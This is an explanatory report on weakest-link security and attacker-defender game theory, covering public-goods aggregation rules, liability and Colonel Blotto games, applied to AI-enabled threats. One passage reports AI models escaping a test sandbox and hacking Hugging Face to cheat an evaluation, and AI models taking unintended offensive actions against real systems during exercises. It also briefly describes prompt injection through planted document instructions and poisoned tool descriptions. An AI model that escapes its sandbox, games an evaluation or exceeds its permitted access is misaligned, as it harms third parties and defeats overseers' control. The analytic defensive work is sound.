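# Defending against capable adversaries when security depends on the weakest link

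## What weakest-link security means

Weakest-link security means that a defender must hold everywhere, because an attacker who gets in anywhere has won. If an enemy forces one of a walled city's fifty gates, they are inside the city and behind the other forty-nine, so the strength of those gates hardly matters. A company network is similar if every laptop on it can reach the payroll server, because a thief then needs only one laptop.

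A *target* is anything an attacker may try to breach, such as a gate, a laptop, a hospital, a supply chain or a whole population. The *attack surface* is the full set of targets and routes by which an attack could succeed. It usually includes things the defender has never listed, such as a drain under a wall. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) formalizes the idea for AI systems. It defines X as the set of attacks that a system currently admits and D as the set that its defenses stop. The system is still vulnerable to any attack that is in X but not in D. For example, if an AI assistant reads documents for its user, someone can plant instructions in a document, so any document the assistant opens is a possible route in, even when the user's own request is harmless. X can also grow, and an ordinary software update can add to it without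 anybody noticing. If the developer lets the assistant handle longer conversations, attacks that would not have fitted into short ones become possible.

The *defender* is whoever wants to protect the targets and has resources to do so. In practice, this is often thousands of separate parties with no shared budget. The *attacker* is whoever wants a breach. There are two main ways to counter an attacker. *Broad defense* means protecting all or nearly all targets well enough that attacks fail or do limited harm, which for the city means sound hinges on fifty gates. *Prevention* means reducing the number or capability of attackers before they can strike, for instance by breaking up the raiding party before it marches. The central question is how far broad defense can go before safety must depend on prevention.

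### Storms and raiders

The saying that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link conflates two different calculations. For the first, suppose a storm hits all fifty gates of a city at once, and each gate holds with probability 0.99, independently of the rest. The probability that all fifty hold is 0.99^50, or about 61%. Every gate counts equally in this calculation, and the city is at risk because it has so many. With a hundred gates, the probability that all hold would fall to 37%.

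Now replace the storm with a raider who has one attempt and has walked the wall beforehand. If all the gates really are equally good, the raider fails 99 times in 100, and the number of gates is no help. Real walls are uneven, though. Let one gate have a rotten hinge and hold only half the time. A raider who picks a gate blindly gets in about 2% of the time, since the rotten gate seldom comes up. A raider who knows the wall gets in 50% of the time. If the city then makes the other forty-nine gates perfect, the blind raider's chance falls from 2% to 1% and the informed raider's chance does not move at all. This is the weakest-link rule in its strict form: overall security equals the lowest individual level. (Economists set it beside a summation rule, under which efforts add up, and a best-shot rule, under which only the highest counts.)

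The two calculations become the same when the attacker can keep trying. An attacker who can strike all fifty sound gates, with an independent chance at each, has the same 39% chance as the storm of breaking at least one. An attacker who can return to the same sound gate again and again has a better than even chance of breaking it within sixty-nine attempts. After a bomb in a Brighton hotel failed to kill Margaret Thatcher in the 1980s, the IRA said in a public statement, "We only have to be lucky once." Arce, Kovenock and Roberson (2012), in *Weakest-Link Attacker-Defender Games With Multiple Attack Technologies*, quote this to explain why they model a government's success as stopping every attack on every target.

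Engineers have good methods for analyzing the risk from storms, but these methods go wrong when applied to intelligent attackers. Bier, Cox and Azaiez (2009) explain in *Game Theoretic Risk Analysis of Security Threats* that standard risk analysis holds the hazard fixed while the analyst tries out improvements, whereas an intelligent attacker reacts to them. In their example, the United States responds to anthrax in the mail by publicly installing sterilizing equipment in every post office. An analyst who held the threat fixed would have credited the equipment with a large gain in safety, but the next attacker might have used a private courier instead.

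They make a related criticism of a formula that the US Department of Homeland Security has relied on for chemical plants, in which risk is threat times vulnerability times consequence. The formula can mislead when an attacker picks targets because they are vulnerable and valuable. Suppose an attack on one plant has a 10% chance of succeeding and would cost $1 million if it did, while an attack on a second plant has a 90% chance and would cost $9 million. Multiplying the average vulnerability by the average cost gives an expected loss of $2.5 million per attack. But an attacker who can tell the plants apart will choose the second, where the expected loss is $8.1 million. Threat estimates can also become wrong because officials act on them. If officials guard a site they rated as high-risk, the attacker goes to one they rated as safe.

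Probability can still be useful here. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, object to the view that security failures can't be modelled probabilistically because they are deliberate. They compare it to an older claim that software failures were "systematic" and so beyond probability, and think both views misidentify where the uncertainty lies. That seems right, and it is compatible with the complaint about static threats. A defender who is uncertain about what an attacker knows and will do can sensibly assign probabilities to it, but needs to revise them after changing the defenses. Bier and colleagues themselves see a role for risk analysis once the analyst has worked out how each side will respond to the other.

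### What makes an attacker strategically capable

An attacker can be skilled without being strategic. A program that tries the same stolen password on every machine it reaches may do a great deal of damage, but its behavior stays the same, so a defender can tune against it. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) distinguishes naive attackers from strategic ones. Its main model assumes naive attackers, whose statistics stay constant. A strategic attacker chooses each action based on how the system responded to the previous ones, and may want something other than a visible failure, such as a long period of quiet spying. Defenders therefore have to work out which kind of attacker they face before they know how to respond.

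In this report, "strategically capable" attackers can, to varying degrees, choose targets, learn from what happens, conceal their actions, wait for a good moment, and coordinate several attacks or attackers. An attacker may have some of these abilities without the others.

Attackers consider costs and returns, as well as weakness, when they choose targets. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, start from the rule that nobody launches an attack when the next dollar spent on it is expected to return less than a dollar. They argue that many poorly defended companies have escaped so far because skilled attackers were scarce and had better uses for their time. A weak link can therefore go unattacked for years, and that record is little evidence of how it would fare if attacks became cheap.

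### People using AI, and AI systems acting on their own account

Two kinds of adversary involve AI. The first is a person or group that uses AI to attack. In November 2026 Google's threat analysts described Russian-speaking hackers who ran intrusions from start to finish without a human directing any stage. According to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026), the system compared widely used software before and after each security update to infer which flaw the update had fixed, then wrote and launched an attack on that flaw. Data on the hackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Of the five abilities, the system was good at learning, because it used defenders' repairs to find flaws, but poor at concealment, because its tools left noisy traces. Although the work was automated, the hackers set its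 aims.

The other kind of adversary is an AI system that pursues a goal its developers did not intend. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment that was supposed to have no internet access and had then hacked into Hugging Face, a company whose platform AI developers use to share models. The models did this to cheat on an evaluation, according to *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026), and nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face.

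The line between the two kinds is blurrier than the definitions suggest. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published an assessment of incidents in which Claude had taken offensive actions against real systems during cybersecurity exercises. People had set the exercises, but no one intended those actions. The models took up no aim beyond solving the exercises, and in some cases they tried to stop the task. Anthropic also reported that each incident involved a single copy of Claude, which did not try to coordinate with other agents or hide what it had done. That is well short of an adversary with all five abilities, but it is evidence only about those incidents, and the coming sections mostly model a much more capable opponent.

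Those models treat human and AI adversaries alike. The inputs to a typical model are the attacker's budget, which targets are open, what the attacker gains from a breach, and how spending affects the chance of success. None of these depends on whether the attacker is a person, so a result about gates and raiders also applies to an AI system that fits the same description. Whether the attacker is human matters much more for prevention. Murphy and Stone point out that the threat of prosecution deters some people who would otherwise find an attack worthwhile. An AI system can't be prosecuted, but its developer may be able to retrain it or shut it down, and that kind of control is hard to get over a hacker abroad.

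### Some terms from game theory

An *equilibrium* is a set of plans, one for each party, in which no party could do better by changing only its own plan. For example, everyone in a country driving on the right is an equilibrium, because no single driver gains by moving to the left.

Contests between attackers and defenders often have no equilibrium in which each side sticks to one action. Suppose a city has two gates and one guard. If the guard always stands at the east gate, the raider will go west. The guard should then move to the west gate, and the raider should switch to the east. Each side can instead use a *mixed strategy*, which chooses among actions at random with set probabilities so that an opponent cannot predict the choice. If guard and raider each toss a fair coin every night to choose a gate, neither can do better by changing strategy, and the raider finds an unguarded gate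 half the time. If the east gate leads to three times as much grain as the west gate, the guard should stand there three nights in four, so that the raider expects the same haul from either gate. Defenders commonly use this kind of randomness, and Arce and colleagues mention random monitoring and deployment in the defense of borders, transport and information networks.

The guard in that example always stops the raider when they meet. A *contest success function* relaxes this assumption by giving each side's chance of winning a target based on what both sides spend on it. In a common version, if the attacker spends *a* and the defender spends *d*, the attacker wins with probability a^m/(a^m + d^m). The exponent m sets how decisive an advantage in spending is. If the attacker spends twice as much as the defender, it wins two times in three when m is 1 and four times in five when m is 2. As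 m grows without limit, the bigger spender always wins. Arce and colleagues use this limiting case, which also appears in the classic Colonel Blotto games, where two sides divide their forces among many targets.

The last term, *offense-defense balance*, here means how much an attacker must spend, relative to the defender, to reach a given chance or degree of success. If a company spends $100,000 protecting a server and an attacker needs $20,000 for an even chance of breaking in, the ratio of attacker to defender spending is one to five and the balance favors offense. Murphy and Stone, who take the term from military studies, use it in a similar way. Other writers use it for the extent of damage, or for how strongly states are tempted to attack, and *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) expresses doubt that any single definition is feasible.

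Even with the definition fixed, the cost figure applies only to a particular operation. Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, argues that it makes no sense to ask who has the advantage in cyberspace as a whole. Breaking into an information system is fairly cheap, but making the machinery it controls fail in a chosen way requires knowledge that engineers mostly haven't written down. She examines Stuxnet, the American and Israeli operation against Iran's uranium enrichment, and estimates that it probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran and set the nuclear program back by less than three months. So the $20,000 that gives an attacker even odds of breaking into a server might be far too little to wreck a turbine through it.

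### When one breach is a catastrophe

None of these terms specifies whether one breach ruins the defender or does only limited damage. That depends on the system under attack and can't be derived from the game theory. For example, a city may fall once attackers force its gate, unless it has a second wall around its citadel.

Arce and colleagues give two reasons why a set of targets might obey the weakest-link rule. One is public perception, since voters may count a counterterrorism policy as a failure after one successful attack, even though the country as a whole still functions. The other is the structure of the system. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 was in a bag that another airline had first screened in Malta, and careful screening elsewhere could not make up for that lapse. Even in this case, the rule's application depends on where one draws the system's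 boundary, because the breach destroyed the aircraft but the airline industry kept operating. Other models of infrastructure assume that a successful attack leaves a system running in a degraded state.

Recent attacks using AI have mostly done bounded damage. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports five attacks using AI agents. Four succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure. Under the strict weakest-link rule, Switzerland's defenses failed four times, but the country survived these breaches.

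How much the odds of a breach matter depends on the damage a breach would do. If each of the city's fifty gates has a 1% chance of failing in any given year, the city should expect one breach every two years. If a breach costs $1 million, the city can budget $500,000 a year for it. But if any breach would destroy the city, its chance of lasting a decade is under 1%.

Much of the disagreement in later sections starts from this difference. People who picture attacks like the Swiss ones can accept many failures, and they ask whether broad defense can keep total losses tolerable. Others picture an engineered disease that spreads from a single release, or an AI system that takes over one data center and uses it to take the next. They want a defense that almost never fails, and turn to prevention if that looks unattainable. The two groups may agree on every probability in the model and still disagree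 about whether a breach will spread.

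## How the efforts of many defenders combine

Most of the organizations that defend computers and populations have no common authority that can order them to fix the weakest point, as a city can order its guards to repair the weakest gate. Each decides for itself how much to spend and pays the full cost, but shares the benefit with the others. Economists call such a benefit a *public good* because people enjoy it whether or not they helped pay for it. Someone who leaves the paying to others *free-rides*.

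In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer argued that the extent of free-riding depends on the *aggregation rule*, which combines separate efforts into one level of protection. Brooks retells Hirshleifer's main example in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. Anarchia is a low-lying island where each resident decides how high to build the dike on their own stretch of coast. If the sea tops the lowest section of the dike, the whole island floods. Under this weakest-link rule, the island's protection is X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is the height that resident i builds.

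Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the two other rules with city walls. If the strength of a single wall depends on the total work of its builders, the rule is summation, X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. If the city has several walls and only the tallest one matters, the rule is best-shot, X = max xᵢ.

### Three defenders under each rule

Suppose a hospital, a laboratory and a small clinic share a network of patient records. A breach would cost the hospital $750,000, the laboratory $500,000 and the clinic $250,000. Each can buy security in units of $30,000. If X is the resulting level of protection, on a scale from 0 to 10, the chance of a breach is (1 − X/10)². The chance is 100% when X is 0, 36% when X is 4 and 4% when X is 8, so each additional point of protection reduces the chance by less than the one before.

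If the hospital had to protect the network alone, it would buy eight units. The eighth cuts the chance of a breach from 9% to 4%, which is worth $37,500 to the hospital, while a ninth would be worth only $22,500. By the same reasoning the laboratory would stop at seven units and the clinic at four. What they do as a group depends on the rule:

| Rule | Who buys security | Chance of a breach | Best plan for the three together |
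|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | The hospital buys 8 units, the others none | 4% | 9 units in total |
| Weakest-link | All three buy the same number, anywhere from 0 to 4 | 36% at best | 7 units each |
| Best-shot | One party alone: the hospital (8), the laboratory (7) or the clinic (4) | 4%, 9% or 36% | 9 units from one party |

Under summation, the laboratory and the clinic free-ride on the hospital. A ninth unit would save the three of them a total of $45,000 in expected losses, but none of them alone would save the $30,000 it costs, so nobody buys it.

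Free-riding is impossible under the weakest-link rule, because a clinic that buys nothing gets no protection. But the clinic will not buy more than four units, so the hospital has no reason to either, since its extra units would protect nobody. If all three bought seven units each, their combined cost for security and expected losses would fall from $900,000 to $765,000. The clinic refuses because its own share would rise by $22,500.

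Varian shows that the level of protection depends on each party's benefit-cost ratio, which is its stake in the system divided by what a unit of effort costs it. The highest ratio sets the level under summation, and the lowest sets it under the weakest-link rule. A clinic with as much to lose as the hospital would still stop at four units if security cost it three times as much, perhaps because it had no specialist staff. Adding defenders therefore tends to raise protection under summation, because a larger group is more likely to include somebody who finds protection unusually cheap. It tends to lower protection under the weakest-link rule, because the group is also more likely to include somebody who finds it unusually expensive. If all the parties were identical, they could reach the best level for the group under the weakest-link rule without outside help.

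Varian also treats best-shot as equivalent to summation and concludes that the party with the highest ratio does all the work, but in the example this is only one possible outcome. Suppose the laboratory has already bought seven units. Under summation, the hospital would add an eighth, and the laboratory would then cut back until the hospital was providing all the units. Under best-shot, the hospital can't add to the laboratory's units. It would have to spend $240,000 on eight of its own, which would only cut the chance of a breach from 9% to 4%, so it leaves the defense to the laboratory. Even the clinic could end up as the sole defender, since replacing its four units would cost the hospital exactly as much as it would save.

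Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, prove the general version. Exactly one party contributes, and it can be anyone who would provide enough that nobody else prefers to take over. They also show that the provider and the free-rider can both gain if the provider pays the free-rider to do the job instead. In their example, two people each have an income of 8, and each one's welfare is the income they keep multiplied by the level of the public good. If one of them provides the good alone, they give 4, which leaves them with a welfare of 16 and the free-rider with 32. If the provider instead gives 4 of their income to the free-rider, the free-rider has 12, becomes the only one willing to provide the good, and contributes 6. The original provider's welfare rises to 24 and the original free-rider's to 36.

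### Why weakest-link defenders can settle for too little

Any common level from zero to four units is an equilibrium for the hospital, laboratory and clinic. If two of them buy two units each, the other would waste money on a third unit, and buying only one would lower everyone's protection, including its own. Zero is also an equilibrium because a unit adds no protection if the others buy none. All three would prefer four units each to two, but none of them can raise the level of protection by buying more alone.

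Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, places the outcome at the top of this range, at the most effort the least willing member will make. Varian gives a reason to expect this when the parties act in turn. The first party knows that the second will match its effort up to the second's own limit, so it has no reason to start with low effort.

When defenders act at the same time, each needs to trust the others to contribute. Brooks reproduces a textbook example in which each of two players gives up 1 by contributing and receives 2 only if both contribute. A player should contribute only if the other is at least 50% likely to do so. This threshold rises with more players. If the benefit depends on nine others who decide independently, each of them has to be about 93% likely to contribute, and with ninety-nine others the figure is 99.3%. A defender may therefore hold back because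 it doubts that everyone else will contribute, even if it has no wish to free-ride.

One remedy is a binding promise. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) examines players who can commit in advance to a rule for responding to one another, for instance through a program that carries out an agreement automatically. In weakest-link games, the rule that stands out is to match the lowest contribution. A player who commits to this rule can offer a high level of effort without the risk of being the only one to make that effort.

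### Between the three rules

Real systems seldom follow one of the rules exactly. If a few weak laptops make a network easier to enter but good monitoring partly compensates, the network lies between weakest-link and summation. Hirshleifer describes such cases by ranking the contributions from smallest to largest and giving the smaller ones more weight. Equal weights give summation, and putting all the weight on the smallest gives the weakest-link rule.

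Cornes and Hartley use a formula known as CES, for "constant elasticity of substitution":

X = (β₁x₁^ρ + β₂x₂^ρ + … + βₙxₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weights β measure how much each party matters, and ρ sets how well one party's effort can substitute for another's. At ρ = 1, protection is the weighted sum of the parties' efforts. The formula approaches the weakest-link rule as ρ falls toward minus infinity, and the best-shot rule as ρ rises toward infinity. If two parties have weights of one half each and efforts of 2 and 8, protection is 5 when ρ is 1, 3.2 when ρ is −1, and close to 2 when ρ is very low. At ρ = −1, money does far more good when spent on the weaker party, because one more unit of effort there adds 1.16 to protection, while one more unit from the stronger party adds 0.07.

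The intermediate cases also cast doubt on the hope that weakest-link defenders will reach the best equilibrium in their range. Under standard assumptions about preferences, Cornes and Hartley find a single equilibrium for every ρ below 1 (leaving zero aside). As ρ falls toward the weakest-link case, this equilibrium approaches a point below the top of that range. In one of their examples, with suitable numbers, each party has an income of 12 and the best weakest-link equilibrium is 6 however many parties there are. The equilibrium selected by lowering ρ is 4 for two parties, 3 for three and 1 for eleven, and it shrinks toward zero as more parties are added. Other ways of selecting an equilibrium are possible, but this one agrees with their reading of the experiments, in which groups often fail to reach the outcome that is best for all of them.

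### Liability and subsidy

According to Varian, how a court or regulator should correct too little effort depends on the rule for combining efforts. Under summation, the regulator should fine the party that can reduce the risk most cheaply, by an amount equal to everyone else's losses. In the example, all three parties pay the same price for security, so the regulator could pick the hospital. The hospital would then buy the ninth unit, because it would face a $750,000 fine on top of its own $750,000 loss. Having the hospital pay that money to the laboratory and the clinic as compensation would also work, although Varian warns that generous compensation can tempt people to seek out harm.

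This kind of compensation, which lawyers call strict liability, fails under the weakest-link rule. If the clinic had to pay for every loss, however careful it had been, the hospital and the laboratory would be fully covered and could stop spending, leaving the network unprotected. Varian instead proposes a negligence rule, under which the court sets a standard of due care, here seven units, and a party is liable only if it fell short. Each of the three then prefers to meet the standard if the others do. The standard also gives everyone one of the many equilibria to aim for.

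A negligence rule requires a court to establish who failed to take reasonable care, which may be difficult when AI agents are involved. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, point out that agents belonging to different owners can cause harm by interacting, even when each one works as specified. Investigators may then find no clear causal chain on which to base liability.

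Varian derives no result about subsidies, but a subsidy could help in this example. If the hospital and the laboratory paid half of the clinic's security bill, the clinic would choose to raise its security to seven units. The subsidy would cost them $105,000, and the better protection would be worth $157,500 to them after they paid for their own extra units. If they divided the cost of the subsidy suitably, all three would be better off. A negligence rule would also get the clinic to seven units, but the clinic would pay the whole bill, which may matter a good deal if it is close to bankruptcy.

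### What happened in experiments

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1987), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, had subjects play under all three rules to test the theory's prediction that people free-ride least under weakest-link and most under best-shot. When players moved in turn, the results strongly confirmed the prediction. When they submitted sealed bids at the same time, they made only partial progress toward the theoretical ideal. This is roughly what one would expect if players don't need to trust someone whose move they can see.

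A later experiment added a problem most defenders face, not knowing how much protection is enough. In *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024) put 580 university students in Vienna into groups of ten and gave each student 20 tokens. Contributions brought everyone a small return, but their main purpose was to reach a threshold. If the group missed it, every member lost €15. In the weakest-link version, each student had to contribute at least the threshold, which was either 15 tokens or a random number from 10 to 20. In the summation version, the group needed a total of either 150 tokens or a random number from 100 to 200. Keeping all 20 tokens saved a student only €6, so contributing 15 was well worthwhile if the group then reached the threshold. Before deciding, the students exchanged non-binding pledges.

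When the students knew the threshold, 90% of weakest-link groups succeeded. The average chance of success was 15% when the threshold could fall anywhere in a wide range, and only 46% even when the students knew it was 14, 15 or 16. In the summation groups, the success rate was 60% with a known threshold and 50% with the wide range, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The average contribution hardly changed in either version, but a small minority hurt the weakest-link groups. When the threshold was uncertain, 5% of the students contributed nothing, and a random group of ten has a 40% chance of including at least one of them. In the summation groups, other members could make up for them.

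This result runs against the equilibrium analysis in the same paper. In that analysis, wide uncertainty removes every cooperative equilibrium under summation, where each player's contribution only slightly changes the odds, but leaves many under the weakest-link rule, where any one player can make the group fail. Yet the weakest-link groups collapsed in the experiment. The summation result is less secure, because earlier experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg found that uncertainty cut success under summation from 80% to 7%. Carlsson and colleagues think the difference may depend on whether people keep their pledges, since players in one of those earlier experiments contributed only about half of what they had promised.

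Pledges mattered a great deal in Vienna. In an earlier round without them, weakest-link groups succeeded 30% of the time with a known threshold and 2% with an uncertain one. This suggests that a clear, public minimum standard for security may help beyond its legal force, because defenders can all match the same number instead of guessing how much is enough. However, each version had only eight or ten groups, and all the players had equal resources, unlike a hospital and a clinic.

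### Which rule fits which protective task

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, sorts AI safety work by these rules. It classifies technical breakthroughs, such as better ways of proving that software behaves as intended, as best-shot, and the development of common standards for safety assessment as summation. It classifies basic safety capabilities and monitoring as weakest-link, because unsafe AI development in any one country could endanger all the others.

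The same sorting is useful for defenses against AI-enabled attacks if it is applied to each stage of a task separately. Discovering a repair for a software flaw, or a vaccine for a new disease, is close to best-shot. Once one team has a vaccine that works well, another team's weaker one adds little. Until then, a second team is valuable in case the first fails. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) models two parties who each choose how likely their own measure is to work, when one working measure protects both. In one example, a party on its own would aim for a 50% chance of success. If each counts on the other, both aim for 33%, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 56%. Had both stayed at 50%, that chance would have been 75%, and each would have been better off despite the extra effort. So both parties make some effort, unlike under the pure best-shot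 rule, but they make too little.

Monitoring is harder to classify. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) describes the pooling of warning signs across organizations as a public good that no single defender can produce, because each sees only its own systems. That looks like summation, at least when the same attack hits many places, since every report adds information and one missing report does limited harm. Blomquist and colleagues have disease surveillance in mind, and their label fits an outbreak that begins in the one country where nobody is looking. Monitoring might even be best-shot if any alarm reaches everybody in time, because a single good detector could then be enough. The right label depends on where a threat first becomes visible and how quickly it spreads from there.

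Installing repairs everywhere is closer to a weakest-link problem, but only if one unrepaired machine gives attackers access to others. If each machine exposes only its own contents, repairing 98% of equally valuable machines prevents 98% of the damage. Vaccine doses from different factories add up, and so, roughly, does the protection from each person vaccinated. But if the aim is to eradicate the disease, success depends on the last unvaccinated region. A government that funds only the search for repairs and vaccines may therefore still lack protection, because the search needs only one success while the later stages depend on many other people.

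Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that networks of AI agents may follow the weakest-link rule. Their example is a server that offers agents tools, such as access to files, along with descriptions of how to use them. If someone poisons the descriptions, every agent that connects to the server is compromised. They conclude that compliance by the major companies is not enough, which undermines the usual regulatory strategy of concentrating on the largest firms. They also conclude that voluntary guidance is unlikely to protect the system adequately. The argument is strongest for agents that share a server or pass instructions to one another. A poisoned server does not directly affect an agent that never contacts it, so how far the rule extends depends on how the agents are connected.

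A company that invests in robust monitoring pays the full cost but gets only a fraction of the benefit, which is a free-rider problem. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI agents in finance, where one party's poor protection raises its neighbors' risk and total investment falls short of what would be best for the group. In a single network, companies can free-ride on shared monitoring while one careless operator undoes the work of careful ones.

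The quality of a protective tool can also affect who buys it. *A Local Mean Field Analysis of Security Investments in Networks* (2008) models computers that can infect one another. If the tool gives complete protection, some owners buy it and the rest free-ride on the lower level of infection. If the tool is weak, nobody buys it, because infections still get through and a few buyers cannot reduce them enough to make the tool worthwhile for the next owner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes these outcomes, since nobody can free-ride on a good that nobody produces. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) adds that even when every new buyer makes the whole network safer, the incentive to buy can fall as more people do so. A campaign to get people to install a good tool may therefore go well at first and then stall.

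Defenders can sometimes escape the weakest-link rule. Brooks objects that nothing stops a resident of Anarchia from building a dike around their own land. If two people share a square island equally, a common dike has to cover four sides. If one resident encloses their own half instead, they build the equivalent of three sides, and the neighbor, who can use the inner wall, builds two. Together they build five sides instead of four, but the first resident no longer depends on the neighbor's dike. Similarly, a company that cuts its payroll server off from its laptops takes on extra work to make the server less dependent on the laptops' security.

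### Defenders without an opponent

In nearly all of these models, the defenders respond to one another, but the threat does not respond to the defenders. The height of the sea around Anarchia does not depend on the dikes, and the random threshold in Vienna did not change when students contributed more. The hospital example makes the same assumption by using a fixed formula for the chance of a breach. If an attacker chooses the target, one defender's effort can even endanger another instead of helping, because better protection at the clinic may send a thief to the laboratory.

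Varian briefly adds an adversary, in a contest where the chance of failure depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. If the defender's cost of effort, relative to its stake, is lower than the attacker's, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to keep it away. If it is higher, the defender has to make the greatest effort it can and the attacker keeps attacking. The contest has only one target, so the attacker cannot choose where to attack.

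*The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016) models a contest between a group of weakest-link defenders and a group of attackers who follow the best-shot rule. The attackers also have a free-rider problem, in which one attacker does all the work and the others contribute nothing. The active attacker may value success less than the others do.

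## Colonel Blotto games and the cost of covering every target

The *Colonel Blotto game* is the standard model for defending several targets without knowing which ones an attacker will choose. Two sides each divide a fixed budget of, say, money, guards or computing power among the same targets at the same time, and whichever side puts more on a target wins it. Each side wants to win as many targets as it can, or the most valuable ones if they differ in value.

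The mathematician Émile Borel described the first version of the Colonel Blotto game in 1921. In a 1950 memorandum for the US Air Force, Gross and Wagner named the game and solved it for two targets and unequal budgets. According to *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026), this remained the state of the art for over fifty years. In 2006, the economist Brian Roberson solved the game for unequal budgets and three or more equally valuable targets.

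The game is hard even with only three targets. Suppose each side has 12 units. If the defender puts 4 on each target, the attacker can send 6, 6 and 0 and take two. If the defender chooses 6, 4 and 2, the attacker can send 0, 6 and 6 and again take two. No other fixed division does better, because the two weakest targets never hold more than 8 units between them, so an attacker who knows the division can ignore the strongest target and take the other two with slightly more than 8 units. The attacker has the same difficulty, since a defender who expects 6, 6 and 0 can answer with 7, 0 and 5 and hold two targets.

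Both sides therefore need a mixed strategy. With equal budgets, each side randomizes so that the amount on any one target is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 8. Against this strategy, each unit adds one-eighth to the chance of winning its target, up to 8 units per target. Within that limit, a player with twelve units wins one and a half targets on average however they are divided, so neither side can gain by changing its plan.

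However, the three amounts must add up to 12 every time, so a player can't draw them independently. A high amount on one target means less for the others. In *The Colonel Blotto game with applications*, Roberson first works out how the amount on each target should vary separately, then finds a way to link the amounts so that they fit the budget.

### When each side counts the targets it wins

The *General Lotto game* avoids the linking problem by requiring each side to keep to its budget only on average. A player with a budget of 12 may spend 20 on one occasion and 4 on the next. This makes the game much easier to solve. If the defender has budget X, the attacker has budget Y, and each side simply adds up the value of the targets it wins, the defender keeps this share of the total:

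- X/(2Y) if X is less than Y
- 1 − Y/(2X) if X is at least Y

With equal budgets, the defender keeps half, and with ten times the attacker's budget, it keeps 95%. The number of targets does not appear in the formula.

To see where the 95% comes from, suppose there are 100 equally valuable targets, X is 10 and Y is 1. The defender puts a random amount between 0 and 0.2 on each target, which averages 0.1. The attacker doesn't have enough to match that everywhere, so it skips each target with probability 90% and otherwise puts a random amount from the same range on it. It therefore attacks about ten targets, has an even chance at each, and wins about five.

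Paarporn and Marden report that the strict Blotto game gives exactly the same payoffs as the Lotto version when the weaker side's budget is at least 2/n of the stronger side's, where n is the number of equally valuable targets. They consider the Lotto version an accurate approximation for ten or more targets.

The formula also applies to defenders who share an enemy. Suppose a hospital has 64 units to defend its records, and a clinic has 1 unit to defend a separate set of equal value. An attacker has 100 units to divide between them. The attacker does best by sending about 89 units against the hospital and 11 against the clinic, so the hospital keeps 36% of its records and the clinic keeps 4.5%.

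Suppose the hospital gives 15 of its units to the clinic. Before the gift, the attacker needed only 11 units to take nearly everything the clinic had. Now the clinic is harder to attack, so the attacker moves about 25 units there from the hospital. The hospital keeps 38.5% of its records and the clinic keeps 22%. Paarporn and Marden describe a theorem showing that such gifts can benefit both defenders across a range of budgets. Subsidizing a weak neighbor can therefore help the giver even when the two share no network and a breach at one does no harm to the other. Discarding resources never helps a defender in this model, although giving up some of its targets sometimes does.

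### When one breach decides everything

Now suppose the weakest-link rule applies. The budgets work as before, but the defender's chance of holding every target is:

- X/(2nY) if X is less than nY
- 1 − nY/(2X) if X is at least nY

The defender does exactly as well as it would in the counting game against an attacker with n times the budget. With 100 targets and an attacker budget of 1, the two games compare as follows:

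| Defender's budget | Share of value kept when targets are counted | Chance of holding every target |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 5% |
| 50 | 99% | 25% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 50% |
| 200 | 99.75% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 99.95% | 95% |

A defender with ten times the attacker's resources looks very safe when the game counts how many targets each side wins, but almost always fails when it must hold every target. To have a 95% chance of holding them all, it needs a thousand times the attacker's resources.

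The defender draws a random amount and puts that same amount on every target, because extra strength at one target is useless if another is weaker. The attacker picks one target at random and puts everything on it.

When the defender has only 10 units, it leaves all 100 targets undefended 90% of the time. The rest of the time, it puts the same amount, somewhere between 0 and 2 units, on every target. This uses 100 units on average when it defends, or 10 units overall. The attacker puts between 0 and 2 units on one target. The defender wins half the time when it defends, so it wins 5% of the time overall.

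A steady defense would be worse than this strategy. If the defender always put 0.1 on each target, an attacker who knew this could put 0.11 on any one and get in every time. It also matters that the defender leaves all its targets bare at once. If it decided separately for each target, about 90 of the 100 would be bare at any moment, and the attacker could put a tiny amount on every target and be practically certain of finding a bare one.

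With 1,000 units, the defender always defends, putting between 0 and 20 units on each target. The attacker now stays away 90% of the time and saves its resources for the other 10%, when it strikes one target with between 0 and 20 units. Half of those strikes succeed, so the attacker breaks in 5% of the time.

Once the defender's budget X is at least nY, the chance of a breach is nY/(2X). Doubling the defender's budget, removing half the targets, or halving the attacker's budget would each halve that chance, so the choice between broad defense and prevention depends on which of the three numbers is cheapest to change. Reliability gets expensive, because going from 95% to 97.5% would take another 1,000 units, as many as the defender had already spent.

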